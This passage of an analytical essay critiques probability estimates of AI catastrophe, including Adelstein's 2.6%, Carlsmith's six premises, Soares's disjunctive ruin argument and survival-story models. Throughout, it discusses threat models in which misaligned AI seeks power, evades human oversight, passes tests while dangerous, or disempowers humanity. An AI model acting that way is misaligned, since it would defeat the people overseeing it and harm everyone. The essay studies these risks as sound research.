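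The shutdown step also overlaps with the first one. Adelstein's 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence already includes a global ban. If a warning shot from a weaker AI leads to a ban, nobody builds superintelligence, so that case belongs under the first step. Harms objects that the shutdown step requires an AI strong enough to count as superintelligence yet weak enough to catch. Adelstein can answer that he means its weaker predecessors, but then he counts the same outcome in two steps.

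The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a claim about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence, and they want people to stop, so a future in which people do stop is no evidence against them. To compare his view with theirs, Adelstein should leave out both the chance that nobody builds superintelligence and the chance of a shutdown. That leaves 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, nearly three times his 2.6%. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would say about 99%, though Yudkowsky avoids giving a number. Adelstein and Yudkowsky still disagree enormously, but almost entirely about alignment.

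### Dangers that are not on the list

Harms names several routes to disaster that the five steps don't cover. The most obvious is misuse, where somebody uses an obedient AI to do something terrible. Adelstein's 2.6% is only for misaligned AI, and he separately gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, including misuse. If the two figures don't overlap, his total is about 10.6%, so quoting 2.6% as his chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind understates his estimate by a factor of about four.

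Adelstein also leaves out the risk of catastrophe in futures where alignment succeeds, and this omission does more damage to the calculation than the first. Harms paraphrased alignment by default as a future in which "the large majority" of powerful AIs are aligned, and Adelstein accepted the wording. But a single rogue AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance if it could threaten everyone with a weapon that nobody can defend against. Futures with successful alignment make up 82% of the total. If 5% of them ended in catastrophe, that would add about 4 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the entire 2.6%.

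Whether 5% is reasonable depends partly on whether the aligned majority could protect people from the rogue. Robins includes a similar step in his own estimate and gives only an 80% chance that people will enjoy peace once somebody has solved alignment. If the other 20% of cases all ended in catastrophe, Adelstein's total would rise by 16 percentage points.

Harms also mentions that people could lose control gradually, as AI systems outcompete them or as people hand over more and more decisions to keep up. Adelstein's definition of disaster includes disempowerment, so it covers this case. But his 60% estimate for a shutdown relies on an AI doing something shocking. A slow loss of control might never include such a moment, so he would need a lower number for it.

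### Applying general doubt five times

Adelstein worried that people he respects give much higher figures than his. He mentions Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, at about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland at about a third. He answered that anyone who takes "the outside view on each step" will be unsure about many of the steps, so their total would still be near his.

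Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases have turned out, without relying on its particular details. Harms calls doing this at each step a "nonsense move". Someone who imagines a world where superintelligence exists and two attempts at alignment have failed is already relying on particular details, and there are no similar worlds to compare it with. Harms's deliberately bad argument about surviving each of the next hundred years makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

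He is right that this is a bad answer to Shulman. General doubt tends to pull each step's probability towards the middle, so Adelstein is counting the same doubt five times, each time in favour of safety. Shulman could have doubts about the same five steps and still reach 20%.

It would be better to make the adjustment once, at the end. If Adelstein gave 80% weight to his own 2.6% and 20% weight to Shulman's 20%, he would get 6.1%. Adelstein himself points out in the same review that even a little trust in people with high estimates raises a low one considerably. He could also give weight to people with lower estimates. One of Harms's commenters noted that the median answer in a large survey of AI experts was 5%, and that forecasters with strong records tend to say less than 1%. But giving weight to figures below 2.6% can lower his estimate by at most 2.6 points, while giving weight to a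 figure of 20% or 33% can raise it by much more.

However, the objection doesn't refute the 2.6% estimate. Adelstein gives specific reasons for each of his five numbers. If those reasons are good, he doesn't need the remark about the outside view, which comes from his discussion of other people's estimates.

Robins shows how much can depend on a final adjustment. He works through a list of eleven objections to AI doom drawn up by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, and gets a 42% chance of disaster. He then averages this with skilled forecasters' 0.88% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050, giving theirs 60% of the weight, which lowers his answer to 17.4%. A year earlier, he got 37.5% from the same list but cut it to 3.4% with several corrections, including one for the long history of failed predictions of doom. He now thinks most of that cut was a mistake. Applying his new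 weighting to the old 37.5% gives 15.5%, so nearly all of the rise from 3.4% to 17.4% comes from the change in how he adjusted the result.

### Would two stages work better?

Harms proposes replacing the five items with two. The first is that people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and the second is that things might be fine even if they do. All the reasons to expect a ban would then go under the first item and all the reasons to expect safety without a ban under the second, which would make it much harder to count the same argument twice.

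Adelstein's numbers fit this format. Never building superintelligence and shutting it down together cover about 15% of futures. The whole 2.6% risk of disaster falls in the other 85%, so the chance of disaster in those futures is about 3%. This shows readers what they would be disputing, which is his 97% confidence that superintelligence will turn out fine if nobody stops it. Harms says that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom if people build superintelligence is "either overconfident or uninformed".

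Using two stages instead has problems too. Someone who can't decide and gives every stage 50% gets 25% with two stages and about 3% with five. Neither figure comes from evidence about AI, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer 25%.

The second number is also easy to get wrong. In Adelstein's account, people shut AI down only when it is misaligned, so shutdowns remove only dangerous futures. Somebody who overlooked this might multiply the 7.2% chance of disaster without a shutdown by the 85% chance that nobody stops superintelligence and get 6.1%, more than twice the correct answer on Adelstein's assumptions. Merging steps leaves fewer conditional probabilities, but they are harder to estimate.

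I would use both versions. The five steps show which beliefs produce the answer, and the two-stage version is a way to check whether the person who holds those beliefs accepts the result. If Adelstein would not say 97% when asked directly, he should change one of his five estimates.

### How much the answer moves

The simple model of easy and hard alignment gave 30% for further work, and Harms's five conditions gave 33% for a shutdown. The table shows how Adelstein's estimate of 2.6% changes if he accepts one or both of these figures, along with some other adjustments. The other results are illustrations, not anyone's forecast.

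| Change to Adelstein's numbers | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Further alignment work succeeds 90% of the time, not 70% | 0.9% |
| AI is certain to be able to win | 3.2% |
| AI is certain to be able to win, and people are certain to build it | 3.6% |
| Further alignment work succeeds 30% of the time | 6% |
| Further work succeeds 30% of the time and a shutdown 33% | 10% |
| Both of those, and alignment by default succeeds 50% of the time | 17% |

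Lowering just the two numbers that Harms criticises most effectively quadruples the estimated risk. Neither change requires an extreme view. Someone could accept both and still think, as Adelstein does, that alignment by default will probably work.

Some of the disputes affect the estimate much less. Adelstein doubts that intelligence alone would be enough to conquer the world, since John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have done it. Harms replies that AI could copy itself, earn money, hire people and control robots. But Adelstein already gave the AI an 80% chance of winning, so even if Harms is completely right and the chance is 100%, the estimate rises only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

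The estimate depends far more on alignment. Robins gives a 20% chance that aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem. If Adelstein used that in place of his combined 91% and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise from 2.6% to 23%. This one judgement can account for most of the gap between an optimist and a pessimist, and people can gather evidence about it.

The 2.6% therefore doesn't hold up well as a precise estimate. Adelstein expects further alignment work to succeed for the same reasons he expects alignment by default, and his figure for a shutdown requires more international cooperation than his Chernobyl example supports. Correcting for these problems gives something like 5% to 10% for misaligned AI, if we keep his 70% for alignment by default. Harms doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near as high as he and Yudkowsky think. He would have to show that both kinds of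 alignment almost certainly fail, and his objections to Adelstein's arguments don't establish that.

### The debate with Shapira

Adelstein also defended the estimate against Shapira in the Doom Debates episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (10 February 2026). Shapira, who puts his own P(doom) at 50%, raised the multiple-stage fallacy early on. He later commented under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that he hadn't managed to identify what was wrong with Adelstein's stages the way Harms had.

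Adelstein and Shapira spent much of the debate on alignment by default. Adelstein argued that RLHF's success so far suggests AI systems will probably remain compliant. Shapira argued that developers are building "Goal Engines", extremely powerful systems for working out how to achieve any goal. He compared them to nuclear cores with friendly personalities wrapped around them. If somebody stole the engine or removed the wrapper, the power would remain without the friendliness.

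If he is right about how future systems will work, a model could behave well in every test and still lead to disaster if someone stole it. That would cast doubt on Adelstein's 70% and on his assumption that a future with successful alignment is safe. But the argument depends on whether developers, or thieves, can separate an AI's abilities from its values. In current models the same training shapes both, so the nuclear core is a guess about future designs.

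Despite their different estimates, all three men think the danger is unacceptable. Adelstein calls his own 2.6% "insane" and compares it to putting the whole world in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel. Harms praises him for this and wishes more sceptics would say the same. Adelstein worries that people who consider doom nearly certain will treat a ban as the only thing worth attempting, and he also wants much more alignment research. Harms, an alignment researcher, wants companies to stop until that research has caught up. In the Doom Debates episode, Adelstein and Shapira agreed that a global pause might prove necessary.

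## Is AI catastrophe one chain of conditions or many separate routes?

Adelstein started from five things that might prevent disaster. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead listed six conditions that would all have to hold for AI systems to take control from humanity by 2070. He multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks this is backwards because survival requires many things to go right, and a failure at any one of them is enough for ruin.

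### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would do for them.

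| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
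| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith expects a perfectly safe APS system to be very hard to build. He is much less sure that it would be hard to build one that merely behaves safely in the situations it will face, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. The fifth premise goes from a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, to the end of human control. That is a long way, and the world might bring the problem under control before then.

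In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Changing one or two premises is enough to bring the total to about 10%. Treating the first two as certain gives 9.9%, and doubling the fifth to 80% gives 10.3%. He had already warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, since his low and high guesses for the premises produced totals from about 1% to about 40%.

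### How Carlsmith deals with the stages

Carlsmith listed three ways the multiple-stage fallacy might affect his estimate. He might not update enough on the earlier premises when judging the later ones. He might be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so every extra premise would lower the total. And the catastrophe might happen even if a premise were false. But he also saw the opposite danger, that someone who compresses the argument into one or two premises, or guesses the answer directly, may not notice how many conditions the conclusion depends on.

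He accepts that the 5% leaves out some routes to the same disaster. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive, and a system might seek power without having all three APS features. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also gives a reason for a lower estimate. The whole story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks stories of that type usually turn out wrong.

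An appendix repeats the calculation with three premises. APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he again rounds to 5%. He then rewrites both the short and the long version as lists of ways things could turn out fine. In the short one, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible. If they are feasible, there is a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build, and if safe ones are much harder, there is an 80% chance that the dangerous ones won't cause a catastrophe. Together, these give about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of disaster.

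This is a weak check, as Carlsmith more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to make all the versions agree. They still don't quite agree. Any future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version should give at least 5.1%, but it gives 4.6%. The difference is too small to matter for the estimate, though it does suggest that the appendix restates the same judgement and doesn't independently support it.

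### Soares answers the same questions

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, for a total of 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's. None of the gap comes from the format, because both men were answering the same three questions. Soares's figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's on whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070, 2.7 times on the difficulty of alignment, and nearly 5 times on whether deployed, misaligned systems would disempower everyone.

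Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about what happens after somebody deploys a misaligned system. Carlsmith expects failures of growing severity that people may survive and learn from. Soares thinks few AI systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so people may get no warning from smaller failures. He expects them to waste any warning they do get. His example is Covid-19, which cost $10 trillion, yet he did not expect governments to respond by banning even the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but answered that far smaller nuclear accidents had provoked a strong reaction. He also said he was thinking about revising his fifth premise, because trillion-dollar damage and total disempowerment might occur together more often than he had allowed.

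Soares also objected to the method, because someone who cautiously assigns each step a probability of about 50% will get about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two results, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's numbers were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

He then tried the six-premise version himself, choosing numbers off the cuff to the nearest 5%. His total fell from 77% to 69%, which illustrates the effect even in someone looking out for the bias. He gave 100% to the premise about incentives, so assuming it true added no information, and the question about alignment was the same one he had just answered with 95%. This time he said 90%. His answers to the last three premises also multiply to 90%, where he had given the combined question 95%.

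But he lost only 8 points, and his estimate is more than 70 points from Carlsmith's. It is hard to tell whether Carlsmith lost more. If Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises had drifted towards 50%, his three-premise version should have come out well above his six-premise one. It didn't, but he had adjusted it to match the six-premise version. A fair test would give each version to people who had seen neither.

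### Making survival the chain

The positive version in Carlsmith's appendix did not reassure Soares, because any one of its items is enough for safety. Somebody who answers 50% to all six gets a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding disaster. Soares wanted Carlsmith to consider a list of things that survival *requires*, such as at least 20 years to prepare, alignment being pretty easy, and AI researchers who care about alignment and are competent at it. A cautious person might say 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not Soares's own numbers, but the same cautious habits that produce 5% for disaster from one list can produce 77.5% from another.

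Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* gave a longer list in July 2022. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses this post as its disjunctive example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least the breadth of human abilities. Soares thinks survival requires a narrow set of circumstances, and he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He wrote the post because people kept telling him that his doom scenario seemed to require a narrow set of circumstances.

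His list has three groups of conditions. First, the state of the world has to allow a rescue. There must be some way to use early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading developer has to know about it and have enough time to carry it out without interference from rivals or governments. Second, the technical work has to succeed, which requires researchers to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Third, the developer has to function well internally, telling real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and not leaking the technology.

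Suppose survival requires four things, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it. The chance of getting all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, so the chance of ruin is about 87%. If ruin instead requires four things with those same chances, the chance of ruin is about 13%.

| Conditions, at 60% each | Ruin, if ruin needs all of them | Ruin, if survival needs all of them |
|---|---|---|
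| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 13% | 87% |
| 6 | 5% | 95% |

Both columns come from the same multiplication, and the remaining probability goes to the other outcome. To justify the right-hand column, Soares has to show, from knowledge of AI and people, that failing to meet any one of his conditions is fatal.

Soares expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he conceded part of the charge. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably do better on the others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances. For example, suppose there is a 62.5% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of four things has a 90% chance of going right, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives 13%, but the actual chance that all four go right is 41%.

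Soares answers that humanity probably isn't competent. If the chance of competence in that model is only 10%, the chance of survival drops below 7%. He supports this view mainly by citing the American government's handling of Covid-19 and how little alignment research he thinks addresses the real problems. That evidence is relevant, but it bears on one broad judgement. Whether people accept that judgement will determine whether they are pessimistic, regardless of whether the list has three items or fifteen.

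### Do many routes make ruin likely?

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* adds a simpler version of the argument, that there are many bad outcomes for every good one. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody has a 50-50 chance of winning the lottery just because they will either win or not. He is right that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming even odds, but counting outcomes doesn't give their probabilities either, unless something picks among them at random, as a lottery does. Nearly every arrangement of a car's parts fails to make a working car, but factories still produce working cars because they don't arrange the parts at random.

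MIRI replies that today's training methods produce AI systems whose plans are more like random draws from all the plans that would work than like the plans of very clever humans. If so, counting outcomes is more reasonable. The argument then depends on that claim about machine learning, which Carlsmith's premise on alignment also concerns, and the number of bad outcomes adds little.

Adding up the probabilities of many routes to disaster can exaggerate the total risk. Suppose a disaster could happen in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 1%. The total is 20%. Someone who estimates each at 3%, which sounds just as modest, gets 60%. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum called this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, and pointed out that people seldom write the sum down. They just say that the case for disaster "is disjunctive", so the overestimate goes unnoticed.

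Each route needs its own support, and its effect on the total depends on which step it makes more likely. A misaligned AI might use engineered viruses, drones, hacking or bribery, but these alternatives all support Carlsmith's fifth premise, the step from serious damage to total disempowerment. Even if they made that step certain, his total would rise only from 5.1% to 13%, because somebody must still build the system, fail to align it and deploy it. Raising the total much further would require higher probabilities for those earlier premises, or routes that avoid them.

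Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, thinks AI risk is less disjunctive than pessimists claim and, on the whole, more conjunctive than disjunctive. A short list like Carlsmith's may yield a low number because the method is biased or because disaster really does require several things to happen, and he would give some weight to both explanations. His own estimate is around 10%. He disliked the pressure he felt in his circle to treat Soares's comments as having debunked the method.

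Sempere's example is that causing a great catastrophe and killing everyone seem like two distinct steps. They are distinct, but Soares can accept that and still assign the second a 95% probability once the first has happened, so including it as a separate step barely lowers the total probability.

Carlsmith, replying to Soares, made a similar distinction. Some predictions are conjunctive however they are phrased, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, while others look conjunctive only because the forecaster has split them into steps. He thinks the skill is to find the real divisions and make any hidden common factor a separate premise. For Silver's forecast, that premise might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner". For AI, he suggested a sudden jump in capabilities, general human incompetence, or simply "Eliezer is right about stuff".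 He doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon AGI arrives or how well society responds, so he expected these premises to be correlated mostly through how much one trusts the people making the argument.

The number of premises in an argument is a poor guide to how many conditions a catastrophe requires. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, found that pessimistic conclusions came with more premises (5.85 on average) than optimistic or neutral ones. But 76% of conclusions also relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so a short argument may have as many parts as a long one. A premise can also be an independent reason to expect a catastrophe instead of another condition for it, and adding such reasons makes the catastrophe more likely.

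### The dispute over the 80% premise

Carlsmith's estimate came up again in 2025, when Yudkowsky cited it as an example of how badly moderates can go wrong. He was commenting on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky wrote that the estimate "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI", meaning AI that makes and carries out plans.

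Another commenter answered that this was false. Carlsmith gave 80% to the premise "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems". People may try to build something even without strong incentives, and an APS system has to do much more than make plans. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. In the LessWrong version of the discussion, a critic called his description "sneering and misleading" and said Carlsmith's report was an unrepresentative example.

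The commenter who corrected Yudkowsky still thought that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, partly because AI could take over even if the incentives to build APS systems were weak. He put the premise that those incentives would be strong at 90%, and later perhaps 95%. Somebody else thought even 90% was too low, since people were plainly already trying to build such systems, and offered a bet on whether spending would exceed $1 billion a year. The reply was that the premise concerns the time when APS systems become feasible, and by then a different kind of AI might be more competitive. Carlsmith had put the premise at only 80% for a similar reason, which was that collections of specialised systems might perform most tasks.

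One participant complained that Carlsmith hardly explains what counts as a "strong" incentive. Carlsmith gives no threshold, but he does explain "incentives" with an example. He says that if people want tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables. Likewise, there are incentives to build APS systems if the most useful AI turns out to have APS features, even if nobody wants those features for their own sake. That makes the premise easier to satisfy, so Carlsmith's 80% looks low, though not for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

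This premise's probability has little effect on the total, however. Raising it to 100% takes Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%, and so does dropping the premise on the grounds that disaster is just as likely without strong incentives. Even if both complaints about the premise are right, they account for almost none of the gap between 5% and 77%.

### When is a condition really necessary?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the total risk is the chance of disaster along the specified path plus the chance of disaster along any other, and that leaving out the other paths means assuming their probability is zero. Anyone estimating the total risk therefore has to estimate how likely disaster would be if a premise were false, not just ask whether it could still happen.

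Some of Carlsmith's premises are necessary, or nearly so, for an existential catastrophe from losing power to AI. The fifth, that people lose power to AI, is necessary by definition. The fourth, which requires a trillion dollars of damage, is nearly necessary, but Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. A slow takeover of that kind might never include anything people would recognise as damage on that scale.

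By Carlsmith's numbers, the first two premises hold but the third, about alignment, fails in 31% of all futures, meaning that safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones. If AI took over in even a tenth of those futures, his total risk estimate would rise by 3 points, to more than 8%. This could happen if developers skipped an inexpensive precaution, or if careful developers lost business to careless ones. Carlsmith named "alignment is easy but we mess up anyway" as one of his main worries about his list of premises, though he doubted that cases outside it made up as much as half the risk. Looking at how often AI companies use the inexpensive safety methods they already have would provide evidence about this before APS systems exist.

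Soares's conditions need the same treatment, and several of them look helpful but not essential. Carlsmith objected that humanity surely has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture if alignment is easy. If humanity still had a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of the three conditions failed, its overall chance in Soares's example would rise from 22.5% to 46%. In the 2022 post, Soares allowed that good enough technical solutions might make up for a badly run developer or poor global coordination. If there are four independent conditions, each 60% likely to be met, such substitution could lower the chance of ruin from 87% when survival requires all four to 52% when it requires at least three.

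Rewording a condition can also make it necessary. "Somebody deploys an APS system" has fewer exceptions than "there are strong incentives to build APS systems", so it deserves a higher probability. Where rewording doesn't help, each side can estimate the probability of its outcome in the case it left out. Carlsmith could estimate how likely a takeover is when alignment is easy, and Soares could estimate how likely survival is with only ten years to prepare.

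## What does the product show if the list is incomplete or the numbers are uncertain?

Filling in a list is often easier than estimating how likely disaster is in the cases it leaves out. Even without that estimate, a product can give a lower or upper bound on the risk, depending on what is in the list.

Suppose someone lists conditions that are together enough for disaster, and their product is 5%. The risk can't be below 5%, because disaster follows whenever all the conditions hold. It could easily be higher. If disaster still has a 10% chance in futures where at least one condition fails, the total is

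0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5%.

The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith's six premises form a list of this kind, since the last one is that the result is an existential catastrophe. His 5% can support the claim that the risk is at least 5%. It can't show that the risk is low, because unlisted routes could add more risk than the listed one, as they do in this example.

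Now suppose someone lists safeguards, each of which would be enough for survival. Disaster requires every one of them to fail, so the chance that they all fail is an upper bound on the risk. The real risk may be lower, because something not on the list might save people. A list of safeguards can therefore show that the risk is low, but not that it is high.

Both bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Someone who exaggerates the probability of each step toward a disaster can get a "lower bound" far above the true risk.

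The reasoning behind a list can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument for it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is probably too low for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the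 top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

This correction matters most for extreme estimates. When a calculated risk is tiny, nearly any estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed will be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total. Similar doubt lowers an estimate close to 100%. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance of doom, but there is a 10% chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 30%. The total then falls to 92%. For a figure like Carlsmith's, doubt about the argument could move the estimate either way.

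### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use a list of safeguards. They describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years, and raise a difficulty for each:

- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI may help to improve AI, and millions of systems of merely human ability might be dangerous enough.
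- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, even though each country could gain by breaking it.
- In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Cappelen and his co-authors expect its goals to conflict with human ones, because resources are scarce and people will try to control it.
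- In the oversight story, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them. Every method of doing so can fail, and small risks add up.

The time period makes oversight especially demanding. If the risk were the same every year, keeping the total risk below 5% for 3,000 years would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 58,000. But the yearly risk might fall as AI systems help people make other AI systems safer. The three philosophers answer that danger and safety would not increase at the same pace, so there would still be periods when the methods for controlling a new ability lagged behind it.

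They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture of accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and disaster happens only if it gets through every slice. To calculate the risk, they multiply the stories' chances of failure. Their table gives results for five imaginary people and lists each story's chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
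|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The table is correct, but the text around it contains two mistakes. The paper says the optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, so the optimist's is about three times as high. The paper also says that someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25% will get a risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. Neither mistake affects the main argument.

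### Does a low estimate require strong confidence?

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that anyone who disagrees must be very confident in particular survival stories. Suppose the two plateaus together give at most an 80% chance of survival, leaving at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, alignment and oversight must then save humanity more than 75% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

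The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. If alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%, because both fail only a quarter of the time. The two plateaus together reach 80% if each has a chance of about 55%. Someone who gives all four stories 53% gets almost exactly a 5% chance that they all fail. That person thinks each story is only slightly more likely to work than not, which is hardly a strong attitude toward any of them.

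The word "given" should worry this person, because they must still assign oversight 53% after supposing that science hasn't stopped AI, governments haven't banned it and nobody has aligned it. Those failures would be evidence that humanity is bad at this kind of problem, as in the earlier example of the good and bad worlds. The paper itself notes a link between the last two stories, because an AI in conflict with people will be harder to oversee. Someone who gives the stories 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, taking off ten points after each failure, ends with a risk of 8.4%. A low estimate therefore depends on the safeguards not tending to fail together.

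The reported risk also depends on the number of stories. An undecided person who gives every story a 50% chance will report a lower risk the longer the list gets, even though optimists have to do the explaining under the survival-story approach.

### Pairing the two kinds of list

The claim of "at least 5%" also assumes that the four stories cover every way of surviving. The philosopher Leonard Dung questions this assumption in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary on the paper. He describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some misaligned and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He thinks people may be safe from one another for a similar reason, since no single person can destroy humanity and a large group that wanted to would have trouble coordinating. Cappelen and his co-authors treated such futures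 as an extreme case of oversight, but they defined oversight as *people* detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

The list is easy to complete by adding a fifth story called "anything else", as the original paper suggests. Dung answers that this solves only the logical problem, because nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of "anything else" without some idea of what it contains. Broadening an existing story to cover the missing case doesn't help either if the person estimating its probability never thought about that case.

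Lists of disasters have the same difficulty. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways that AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans into five pathways, according to whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody intended the killing. The five pathways cover every possible case, and humanity has to prevent all of them to survive. But the unintended disasters include ones that nobody has imagined, so a complete list of categories doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

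Dung proposes using both kinds of list. People who list survival stories tend to overestimate the risk because they overlook ways to survive, so their estimate serves as an upper bound. People who list destruction stories tend to underestimate it because they overlook ways to be destroyed, so their estimate serves as a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

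For example, someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5.1% as a lower bound and the alignment fan's 21.6% as an upper bound would put the risk between those figures. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, but a lower bound for a short period is also one for a longer period. The definitions are more of a problem, because Carlsmith counts nearly any permanent loss of power to AI, and Cappelen and his co-authors do not. A careful comparison would need one definition for both.

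Dung's test works best on a single person's beliefs. Soares got a 77% risk from Carlsmith's three-premise version, so he has to accept at least a 77% chance that the survival stories all fail, which gives each story an average chance of about 6%. A moderate optimist who gets a 6.25% risk from the survival stories can't also accept Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%. If the conflicting bounds come from two different people, they show only that those people disagree.

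In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, and they accept a future of many competing AIs as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the reasons he might not: illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter. Some other reason might keep him away, but that would be odd, because people know why their friends miss parties.

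But people know this from inviting friends to many parties, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. If the fifth story had a 50% chance of saving humanity when the other four failed, it would halve every risk in the table. For the moderate optimist, even a chance just above 20% would bring the risk below 5%.

Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model in which having many AIs is safer than having one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence turns out aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones could secure a share of the world's resources for people. The model is fragile, as they acknowledge. The AIs might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone even with aligned ones around, and the aligned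 ones might be less capable. The model also treats a 30% chance that alignment works as if it meant that 30% of AIs would be aligned. If every developer uses similar methods, nearly all of the AIs might be aligned or nearly none, and then having many would help much less.

### Safeguards that leak

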